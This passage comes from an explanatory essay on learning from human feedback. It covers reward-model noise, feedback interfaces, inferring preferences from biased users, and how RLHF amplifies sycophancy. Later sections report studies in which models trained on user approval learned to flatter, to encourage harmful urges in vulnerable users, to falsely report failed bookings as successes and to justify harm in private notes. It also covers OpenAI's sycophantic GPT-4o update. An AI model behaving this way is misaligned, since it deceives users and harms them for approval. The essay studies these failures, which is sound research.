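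If every margin shrank by the same proportion, the reward model would still rank all replies in the same order. Wu therefore tested how well each reward model selected replies. For each of 200 prompts, a chatbot wrote 64 replies, and Wu took the one that each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored these picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% reversed there was no improvement.

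The damaged reward models' scores did not reveal this. Their highest score rose with the number of replies they had to choose from, even when half of their training labels were wrong. That is bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of eight. The test is also weakened because the model used as the standard had itself learned from imperfect labels. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu's own participants agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

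### Why close calls matter most

The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Most of the signal remained when Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the widest score gaps, but almost none remained when Wu reversed the 30% with the narrowest gaps. In the second case, DeBERTa's predictions differed from those of the version trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% when half of all labels were wrong.

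Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. In Bradley-Terry training, each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected reply being better. If the preferred reply already scores three points higher, this probability is about 5%, so the model learns little from the pair. If the scores are level, it is 50%. The model therefore learns its finer distinctions from close calls, and learns them backwards when those labels are reversed.

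This can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on a clear pair produces an even stronger correction, about 95%. In clear cases, many other pairs in the data presumably support the right answer and outweigh the error, while close cases have less of this support.

Wu's test is also a worst case. It reversed every close call in the chosen group, whereas someone who can't decide would pick each reply about half the time, so their labels would be uninformative but not consistently wrong. Still, the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that real errors are concentrated in close calls. These errors do more harm if something irrelevant, such as flattery, regularly sways the choice in the same direction.

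Developers could discard uncertain preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it built its reward model from 291 clear ones. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases that could teach a model subtle distinctions. Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are, or asking them to settle on criteria before they choose. Either would let a developer give a hesitant answer less weight without discarding it.

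### What the buttons invite

Someone with a clear and stable opinion still has to express it through whatever the interface offers. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined the affordances of ChatGPT's feedback features, meaning the actions they make easier, harder or impossible. Of the 526 ChatGPT users they surveyed in May 2023, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated reply with the original, and 29% had written a comment.

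The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product or report a technical problem. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for feedback about harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11% of them had received any follow-up from the company.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the interface encourages quick, individual ratings of performance. Users could not discuss a reply with each other or change their feedback later, and people had to use ChatGPT before they could comment on it. This excludes the brother in the quarrel. A model may learn from the woman's approval of a verdict about him, but he can't give feedback on that verdict.

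The survey cannot establish that the buttons caused users to focus on performance, because the researchers had no other interface to compare it with. Most people may just care more about whether a chatbot works. The percentages also do not describe ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers looked for people who had given feedback, and their respondents were mostly young men who followed AI news. The interface has since changed. By May 2024, it offered ready-made categories after a thumbs-down and sometimes asked users to choose between two replies.

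### Four barriers and a redesigned chatbot

Better tools might help people say more in their feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users about what stops them from giving useful feedback. They identified four barriers, each due partly to the user and partly to the chatbot, and built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot with seven tools to overcome them.

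| Barrier | The chatbot's part | The user's part | Tools in FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Gives up or starts again | Comments on highlighted passages; undo and redo |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking | Explanations of how it used the feedback; versions side by side |
| Communication | Asks no questions about unclear requests | Struggles to describe the problem | A panel where the chatbot asks clarifying questions; advice on a message before sending |
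| Informativeness | Does too much or too little | Types "try again" | One-tap instructions that users can edit |

Twenty people then completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application, one with ChatGPT and the other with FeedbackGPT. They spent at least 20 minutes on each task and used the two systems in random order. Two coders labelled a sample of the feedback messages, and one of them labelled the rest.

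With FeedbackGPT, 58% of messages referred to the goal of the task, up from 32%, and 91% specified what to change, up from 66%. The share that were clearly worded rose from 78% to 85%, which was not statistically significant. People still wrote things like "Need one more version". Yet they rated FeedbackGPT highly for helping them express themselves, so feeling understood may be a poor guide to how clear a message is.

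Messages also grew from an average of 242 characters to 585. Sharma and colleagues treat this as richer feedback, but length is a crude measure. Part of the increase may come from the highlighted passages, which FeedbackGPT attached to the user's message.

The extra detail took effort. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and some described a higher mental load. Adobe's *Feedback by design* (2026), a summary by the company where much of the research took place, describes the effort as "productive friction" that participants found acceptable. Participants rated their productivity and the finished text almost the same for both systems, though several said they felt more in control or that the text was more their own. But the participants were volunteers from technology companies and universities, in a session of about an hour. Someone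 who wants a quick answer about hospital transport may not bother with comments and side panels.

The experiment tested whether feedback became more specific, not whether it came closer to what people thought. The clarifying questions in the panel might even create a preference. If the woman feels uneasy about the chatbot's verdict and the panel includes a question about whether the tone was too harsh, she may agree and never work out that the real problem was that her brother's side of the story was missing. An open question, such as "What bothered you?", would leave more of the thinking to her.

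### How giving feedback affects the giver

Correcting a system can also change a person's opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers 90 images in which an AI system had supposedly marked the human faces. Some participants corrected its errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from this. Others only said whether each result was right.

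In fact the researchers had scripted every result. Over three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, and everyone saw 18 errors in total. The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than the others did, even when its accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.

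Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, followed this up with three experiments in which the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Giving feedback did not significantly lower trust or estimates of accuracy in any of them. They state in their abstract that feedback on tasks with a correct answer lowered trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved, but that result comes from 2020.

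The face-marking experiment, with 107 participants, tested separately the effects of correcting errors and of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes judged the system's change over time slightly more negatively than those who only marked results right or wrong. The researchers reused data from the 2020 experiment for two of the four groups, so the results of the two experiments partly overlap.

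In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants gave it no feedback, some corrected the topic and rated the words, and some also chose better words. These differences did not significantly affect their trust or their estimates of accuracy. All groups came to think the system was improving, whereas participants in the face-marking experiment had thought theirs was getting worse.

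Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much room each task leaves for opinion. A face is either there or not, so feedback corrects obvious mistakes. But people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, so choosing them may feel like teaching the system one's own view. The experiments do not isolate this cause, because the textbook passages also had a correct topic, and only the textbook system explained its decisions, which could have made it seem more convincing. Participants in all of the experiments also had to give feedback, while most chatbot users can ignore the feedback buttons.

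If the 2020 result holds for chatbots, someone who has just corrected ten mistakes will rate a system lower than someone who has only read the same output, so comparing their ratings would be misleading. A company that wants high ratings would also have a reason to make corrections harder, which would weaken one of the ways people can contest a system's mistakes.

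## Can a system recover a person's preferences from behaviour alone?

A company that distrusts ratings could instead watch what people do, which requires no extra effort from users. But a choice can come from a preference, a mistake or both, and more data does not always help to tell them apart. Two explanations are identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind could separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: the person's wants, and a "planner" that turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any wants can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. If a woman always answers when her brother rings, she may want to talk to him, she may want to avoid him but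 always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and pick up mechanically. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

People still guess each other's wants fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions that humans share about one another and could not have learned from observation alone. A system that infers preferences needs such assumptions too, so in practice it matters how much each one improves its inferences.

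Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, generously assume that the user is still finding out what she likes but learns well, so that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her best option by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. No method is guaranteed to measure how much she values the others, since she may hardly ever choose them. If she instead settles into a known pattern of noisy choice, her occasional picks of lesser options reveal how much less she values them, much as the 27 votes for reply B did in the Bradley-Terry example.

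### A biased user who looks unbiased

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user whose errors do not decrease with experience. Suppose the woman has two advice chatbots on a platform that records which one she opens but not what happens afterwards. The first chatbot's advice improves things with her brother 20% of the time and the second's 60%, but she has to learn this by trying them.

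In the model, she learns by Thompson sampling. For each chatbot, she has a range of plausible success rates that narrows as she uses it. Each time, she draws a random value from each range and opens the chatbot with the higher value. A chatbot she has rarely tried has a wide range, so she sometimes draws the higher value for it and tries it again.

Her bias lies in how she perceives the results. Let u be the chance that she perceives a success after a real success, and v the chance that she perceives one after a real failure. If a chatbot's true success rate is m, she perceives success at the rate

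um + v(1 − m)

An unbiased user has u = 1 and v = 0, which gives m. Two biased users would perceive the chatbots like this:

| | True rate | u = 1, v = 0.5 | u = 0.2, v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| Second chatbot | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 |

The first user credits all the advice that helped and half of the advice that didn't, but she still comes to prefer the better chatbot. The second user comes to prefer the worse one, perhaps because she finds useful advice painful and useless advice comforting.

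The non-identifiability theorem states that a biased user facing the true rates m is exactly as likely to make any given sequence of choices as an unbiased user facing the rates um + v(1 − m). The proof goes one choice at a time. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to open each chatbot. If they open the same chatbot, they are equally likely to record a success. If they also record the same result, their beliefs still match, and the same argument applies to every later choice.

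Any test that uses only the choices is therefore equally likely to label either user biased. If it wrongly labels the unbiased user biased 30% of the time, it misses the biased user 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with histories of up to 800 choices. Two machine-learning classifiers and the theoretically best decision rule were each correct about 50% of the time.

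How much this matters depends on the bias. The perceived rate can be written as v + (u − v)m, so the order of the options reverses only if v is greater than u. A platform that could safely assume that u is greater than v would still learn which chatbot serves the woman best, without knowing whether she is biased. A platform that could not safely assume this might recommend the worse chatbot to her with growing confidence.

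The theorem also depends on the platform not seeing the outcomes. A simulated observer that saw the real successes and failures could tell the two users apart. The theorem further requires a real outcome that the user can misperceive. Whether advice mended a quarrel is at least partly a matter of fact, but someone who enjoys a film isn't mistaking a failure for a success. For much of what people choose, a system that overruled their experience would have no better measure to use instead.

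### The confirmation trap

In that theorem, u and v don't depend on how sure the woman is. But confirmation bias grows with conviction, because people discount evidence against what they already believe. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* describes a related tendency to learn more from outcomes that favour one's current choice.

Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, tested how other people's opinions affected 111 participants. In one task, participants felt heat on the forearm after seeing ten dots that supposedly showed how painful earlier participants had found it. The dots were actually random. When they indicated high pain, people reported more pain from the same heat, and they learned less from experiences that contradicted the dots. The effect shrank modestly over three days but remained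 substantial. The researchers could separate the bias from the pain because they controlled the heat, but a platform that observes people's choices cannot make that separation.

Biechy and colleagues model a user who always registers a success but often misses a failure. If she expects an option to succeed with probability b, her chance of registering a failure as a failure is at most

C(1 − b)^p

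where C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects 90% success notices at most one failure in 100. At 99%, she notices at most one in 10,000. Each failure she misses counts as a success and makes her surer still.

They prove that such a user can fall into a confirmation trap, in which there is a nonzero probability that she picks an inferior option forever and perceives every outcome as a success. She could escape by noticing a failure or trying another option, but both become less likely with every choice. Their probabilities fall fast enough to add up to a finite total over an endless future, which leaves some chance that neither ever happens. The proof also requires that she does not initially give too much weight to the possibility that a rival option is almost perfect.

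In one simulation, the user initially expected about 67% success from an option that succeeded half the time, and 25% from each of three others, one of which succeeded 80% of the time. The user got stuck on the first option in 1,824 of 4,000 runs. After 1,000 choices, biased users' loss relative to always choosing the best option was 17 times that of unbiased users. These starting beliefs made the trap likely, and the assumed bias is stronger than the one found in the pain experiment, where people still reported more pain when the heat was higher. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a bias can trap people than of how often it does. The model also leaves out what a chatbot tells the user in conversation, which can also reinforce beliefs.

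### Exposing a bias by making things fail

Since watching is not enough, Biechy and colleagues let the system interfere with the user's choices. In the coercive version of their test, the system makes the user choose one option several times in a row, makes it fail each time, and then lets her choose freely. An unbiased user comes to expect less of the option and switches to another, while a user with a strong confirmation bias gives the failures little weight and keeps choosing it.

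In the main example, the user starts with a belief in the option equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, a success rate of about 83%. She expects the two alternatives to succeed 33% and 38% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or 23%, below both alternatives. A biased user who counts every failure as a success raises her estimate to 21/22, or 95%. The user's next choice then shows which type she is with about 95% accuracy. The theorem guarantees that some finite number of failures is enough if the user is confident enough at the start. The general formula gave 260 as a safe number for this example, far more than the simulation needed.

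In the non-coercive version, the system makes the option fail only when the user picks it herself. An unbiased user soon switches to other options, so the failures stop. This version took 27 rounds instead of 16, but the average unbiased user experienced 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

The theorems cover different biases, and two questions remain open:

| | Fixed bias (u and v constant) | Confirmation bias |
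|---|---|---|
| Watching choices | Cannot reveal the bias | The trap can occur; whether watching can reveal the bias is unknown |
| Forcing failures | Useless if v = 0; unresolved if v is above 0 | Reveals the bias if the user is confident enough |

Forced failures are useless when v = 0 because such a user recognises every failure. Her only errors are missed successes, so she reacts to the test exactly as an unbiased user would.

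The test works best on extreme cases. In the main example, the biased user would at first notice about one failure in 3,600. With a weaker bias, where she would notice about one in nine, the coercive version still succeeded after about 24 rounds, but the non-coercive version had not succeeded after 600. The small language model Qwen3-4B also made limited use of the evidence. Given logs of the choices and interventions, it classified users correctly at most 68% of the time in the coercive version and 55% in the non-coercive version, although its confidence scores separated the two groups better than its classifications did.

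Real people could fail the test for other reasons. Someone may return to an option out of habit, which *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* treats as distinct from biased learning, though both produce repeated choices. According to *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, people learned faster from choices they made freely than from choices they were told to make. In the coercive version, an unbiased person might therefore learn too little from the forced rounds and look biased.

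The larger problem is that the system learns about both users by making their beliefs less accurate. The unbiased user in the example believes what the system shows her and ends up expecting 23% success from an option that may be excellent. The biased user becomes even surer of her existing belief. The system also has to hide which failures are staged, since a user who knew would have no reason to change her mind. Even the non-coercive version, which leaves her free to choose, falsifies the results of her choices.

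Biechy and colleagues do not recommend using the test in a product. They expect that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and destroy their trust, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people consent to, with counter-evidence they can verify. A platform could offer to show the woman a record of how earlier advice turned out. A real record would teach her something even if she is not biased. But a few true counterexamples may distinguish biased users from others less clearly than a run of staged failures would, and detecting a bias does not correct it.

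### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Some misleading feedback comes from a mistaken belief about what the AI did. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. A system that accounted for the mistake would learn that people value grasping the ball, not placing the hand in front of it.

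One approach treats each feature of a behaviour as having a fixed value to the evaluator. Her feedback is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly she believes each feature is present, while the behaviour's real worth is the sum weighted by how strongly each feature is actually present. Given her beliefs, a system can work out the values from her feedback and apply them to what really happened.

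One of their examples is a child, Alice, who rates stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives 1 to a story with one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. Doubling the first story would give 2, so the second story's extra unit of non-linear storytelling must be worth 2, and a unit of moral lessons must be worth −1. She gives −3 to a rule-breaking story with a moral, so rule-breaking is worth −2. She gives 0 to a scary story with a moral, so scariness is worth 1. These four ratings are enough to predict how Alice would rate any mixture of the features.

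The method fails if the evaluator never believes that a feature is present. Suppose a programmer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she overlooks. Her ratings contain no information about how she values security flaws, so a reward function that favours them fits her ratings just as well as one that penalises them. Adding a piece of code in which she does spot a flaw solves the problem, even if she still overlooks the first one. In general, the evaluator's beliefs across all the examples must vary enough to cover every combination of features that the AI's behaviour could have.

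This route does not tamper with anyone's experience, but it requires knowing what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest that an AI model could estimate this, for example if developers prompted it to think like a typical human evaluator or used an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part of the proposal speculative and did not test it. The woman's beliefs may also differ from a typical evaluator's. Her thumbs-up should count in favour of fairness if she approved the verdict on her brother because she thought the chatbot had allowed for his side, but not if she knew that it hadn't and enjoyed the verdict anyway. A system that misjudged her beliefs would credit her with a judgement she never made, much as the choice blindness experiments did. Asking her what she thought the chatbot had considered would be safer.

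### When people can also explain themselves

An assistant that shares a user's goals can still have a reason to distort what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, give the example of a woman choosing between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one look as if it has graphics processors. Her choice tells the assistant which kind she prefers, which it can use in later decisions. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the user and assistant can also message each other freely, there is always at least one best strategy in which the assistant distorts nothing and the user picks what she likes. They caution, in discussing a related theorem, that real communication takes time and effort and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other.

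Asking people questions has helped in practice. A robot that learns from demonstrations cannot tell whether a person who ignores a feature of a task doesn't care about it or just hasn't thought about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a system that points out such features in plain language before asking for another demonstration. In a user study with a physical robot, this produced reward functions closer to what people wanted than the alternatives did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines people's choices with their stated reasons, because a choice conveys little information and language alone is often vague.

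But learning from what users say does not automatically overcome the non-identifiability theorem. In the proof, the biased user and her unbiased double perceive the same successes and make the same choices, so their honest reports of whether each piece of advice worked would also match. Those reports would not help the platform tell the two apart. Statements can also introduce errors. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) allows for biases in perception or reporting that make people's predictions of their choices differ from their later choices.

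A person's statements help more when they include something her bias has not already filtered. "My brother hasn't rung since Tuesday" is more useful than "that helped", because she is less likely to get it wrong and someone else could confirm it. She can also explain what she counts as success. If the user with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8 wants advice that mends the quarrel, she seems to have her preferences backwards. If she opens the chatbot at night because she wants comfort, the first one really is better for her, and she is not biased. Her choices would look the same in either case, so the platform would have to ask her which she wants.

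## What happens when a system is trained to earn people's approval?

A company can train a chatbot on a user's thumbs-up without learning why she pressed it. If people tend to press the button for replies that take their side, training makes those replies more common. The size of the increase depends on how often the model already gave such replies and how strongly the developers train it on the feedback.

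### How training multiplies flattery

In the last step of RLHF, developers adjust a model to earn more reward but penalise it for drifting from its starting point. If this works perfectly, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by

exp(reward/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets training change the model a lot. Shapira and colleagues, who use this formula to explain how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, write β for the inverse quantity.

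Suppose that before this step the model has a 30% chance of telling the woman she was right and a 70% chance of asking what her brother had said. The flattering reply scores one point more than the question, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that 73% of raters prefer it. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the flattering reply's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, raising it from 0.3 to 2.22, while the question's weight stays at 0.7. After rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 1, the chance of flattery is 2.22/2.92, or about 76%.

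With β = 0.25, the model would flatter her 96% of the time, although more than a quarter of raters still prefer the question. So training does not simply reproduce the split among raters. The result also depends on how often the model flattered her before training. If it had done so only once in a thousand conversations, the same reward with β = 0.5 would raise this to about seven in a thousand.

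Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(reward/β) among the replies the model already gives. Under light training (large β), this means that agreeing replies score higher on average. Under heavy training (small β), a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that 30% of replies are flattering and the rest are candid. Candid replies always score 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 4. Flattery averages 0.4, and training with β = 5 reduces it to 28% of replies. With β = 0.5, it rises to about 95%, because the model learns to give the kind of flattery that scores 4.

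Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by having it write several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. If flattering replies always score higher than candid ones, the woman gets a candid reply only when every candidate is candid. With four candidates, that happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so she again gets flattery in 76% of cases.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The size of the majority in each comparison matters, as well as how many comparisons each kind of reply wins. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine such pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the correcting replies still earn a higher reward on average. Raters may also favour whichever side the user is on, rather than a fixed side of an issue, so a reward model could learn to back the woman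 in her conversation and her brother in his.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people who hold a mistaken belief will prefer replies that confirm it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are riskier than ratings from outsiders, since a user who asks about her own quarrel may prefer replies that support her side.

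### How often rewards favour agreement

To see whether real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief or an objection from the user. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

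The rewards therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, and stronger selection made the model more truthful on those. The prompts were questions with known answers, though, so the results may not apply when a reward model scores a verdict on the quarrel, which has no correct answer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example with the quarrel, the penalty would be one point, which cancels the flattering reply's advantage and leaves flattery at 30%. They prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising. But it would not make the model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF, and the proof assumes that developers can tell when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Agreement can be hard to spot when it takes the form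 of selective framing, and training might favor flattering replies that go undetected. In the quarrel, the developers would also have to know whether the brother was selfish.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when selecting among replies. "Feedback Fidelity and Personal Sovereignty in Human-AI Feedback Loops" cites their work but does not test the penalty itself.

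### Manipulating simulated users

A model can learn ways to earn approval other than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the updated model in the next round.

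| Setting | What the simulated users did | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Rewarded support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Disliked hearing about errors and could not see that the booking had failed | To report a success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice | Hesitated over a harmful action, and often gave better ratings after taking it | To leave out the risks |
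| Politics | Revealed an opinion in their question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model, which Meta had trained to be safe, behaved well in almost all cases, with some exceptions in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued.

The therapy experiments also included a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

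The formula helps explain why such a small minority is enough. Training changes the probabilities separately for each prompt, and a prompt includes whatever the user has revealed. A model that can recognise the 2% can therefore treat them differently without losing approval from everyone else. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about them and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The woman, by contrast, tells the chatbot about her family, her worries and her temper.

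The first of two remedies the researchers tried was mixing in standard safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without safety data, those tests often showed no change, and with 2% vulnerable users they showed no difference from the original model.

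The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped reporting false successes and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

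Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private notes before it replied. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, but a developer who relied on them to detect bad motives would mostly have found stated concern for the user.

The experiment shows what happens if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and call the advice setting unrealistic. They reply that the result matters if even a small minority of people give such ratings, and it is plausible that someone who badly wants permission to drink would. Most conversations lasted only a turn or two, and the main model had 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemma-2 models, with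 up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems, but all these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### Hearts and thumbs from real people

Studies with real users have since found milder effects. Han and colleagues trained chatbots to earn heart emojis and tested each version on at least a million prompts from users of Meta's assistant. Giving hearts a weight of 0.1 in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

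The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model also began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so these farewells were an easy way to prompt one. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

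Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise in hearts may therefore be good for the company without showing that anyone got better answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of engaging chatbots for a commercial service, reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter. They also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it once they had a concrete answer, so the reward model preferred long answers over clarifying questions. The woman probably would not have rated a question about her brother's side.

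The developers concluded that models of user ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. They kept the models as a source of additional scores for ranking candidate replies. This gives the ratings less influence, but according to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, selecting the highest-ranked reply can also amplify a bias.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed afterwards that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much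 on short-term feedback".

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone who consulted it during a family quarrel could have come away angrier and more certain of being right.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and the company's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns.

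The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win people's approval should do well on a test of whether people approve of it. The testers' impressions were the more independent evidence. OpenAI later called the decision to overrule them "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to offer an optional trial phase.

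These accounts are unusually frank, but they come from the company and were published within a week after the rollback began. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret being flattered, but people who stay pleased with flattery would still reward it.

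### Where sycophancy enters training

If RLHF were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Researchers can check this with open models whose developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example replies. Preference training follows, using either RLHF or a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Some models are finally trained on tasks that software can check.

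Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each of three models. After fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

One of the tests covers advice and personal conflicts, including posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. The scores show how often, in percent, a reply validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing:

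| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The large increase comes with fine-tuning. The test can count replies that comfort someone without endorsing what they did, but that applies equally to every stage.

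Human approval may still have played a part earlier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models wrote many of the example replies, and that those models had gone through preference training. A fine-tuned model could therefore have copied flattery that a larger model had learned from people's ratings. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to the larger models' training.

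"Sycophancy" may also cover behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model families. In one version, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In another, the user objected after the model answered.

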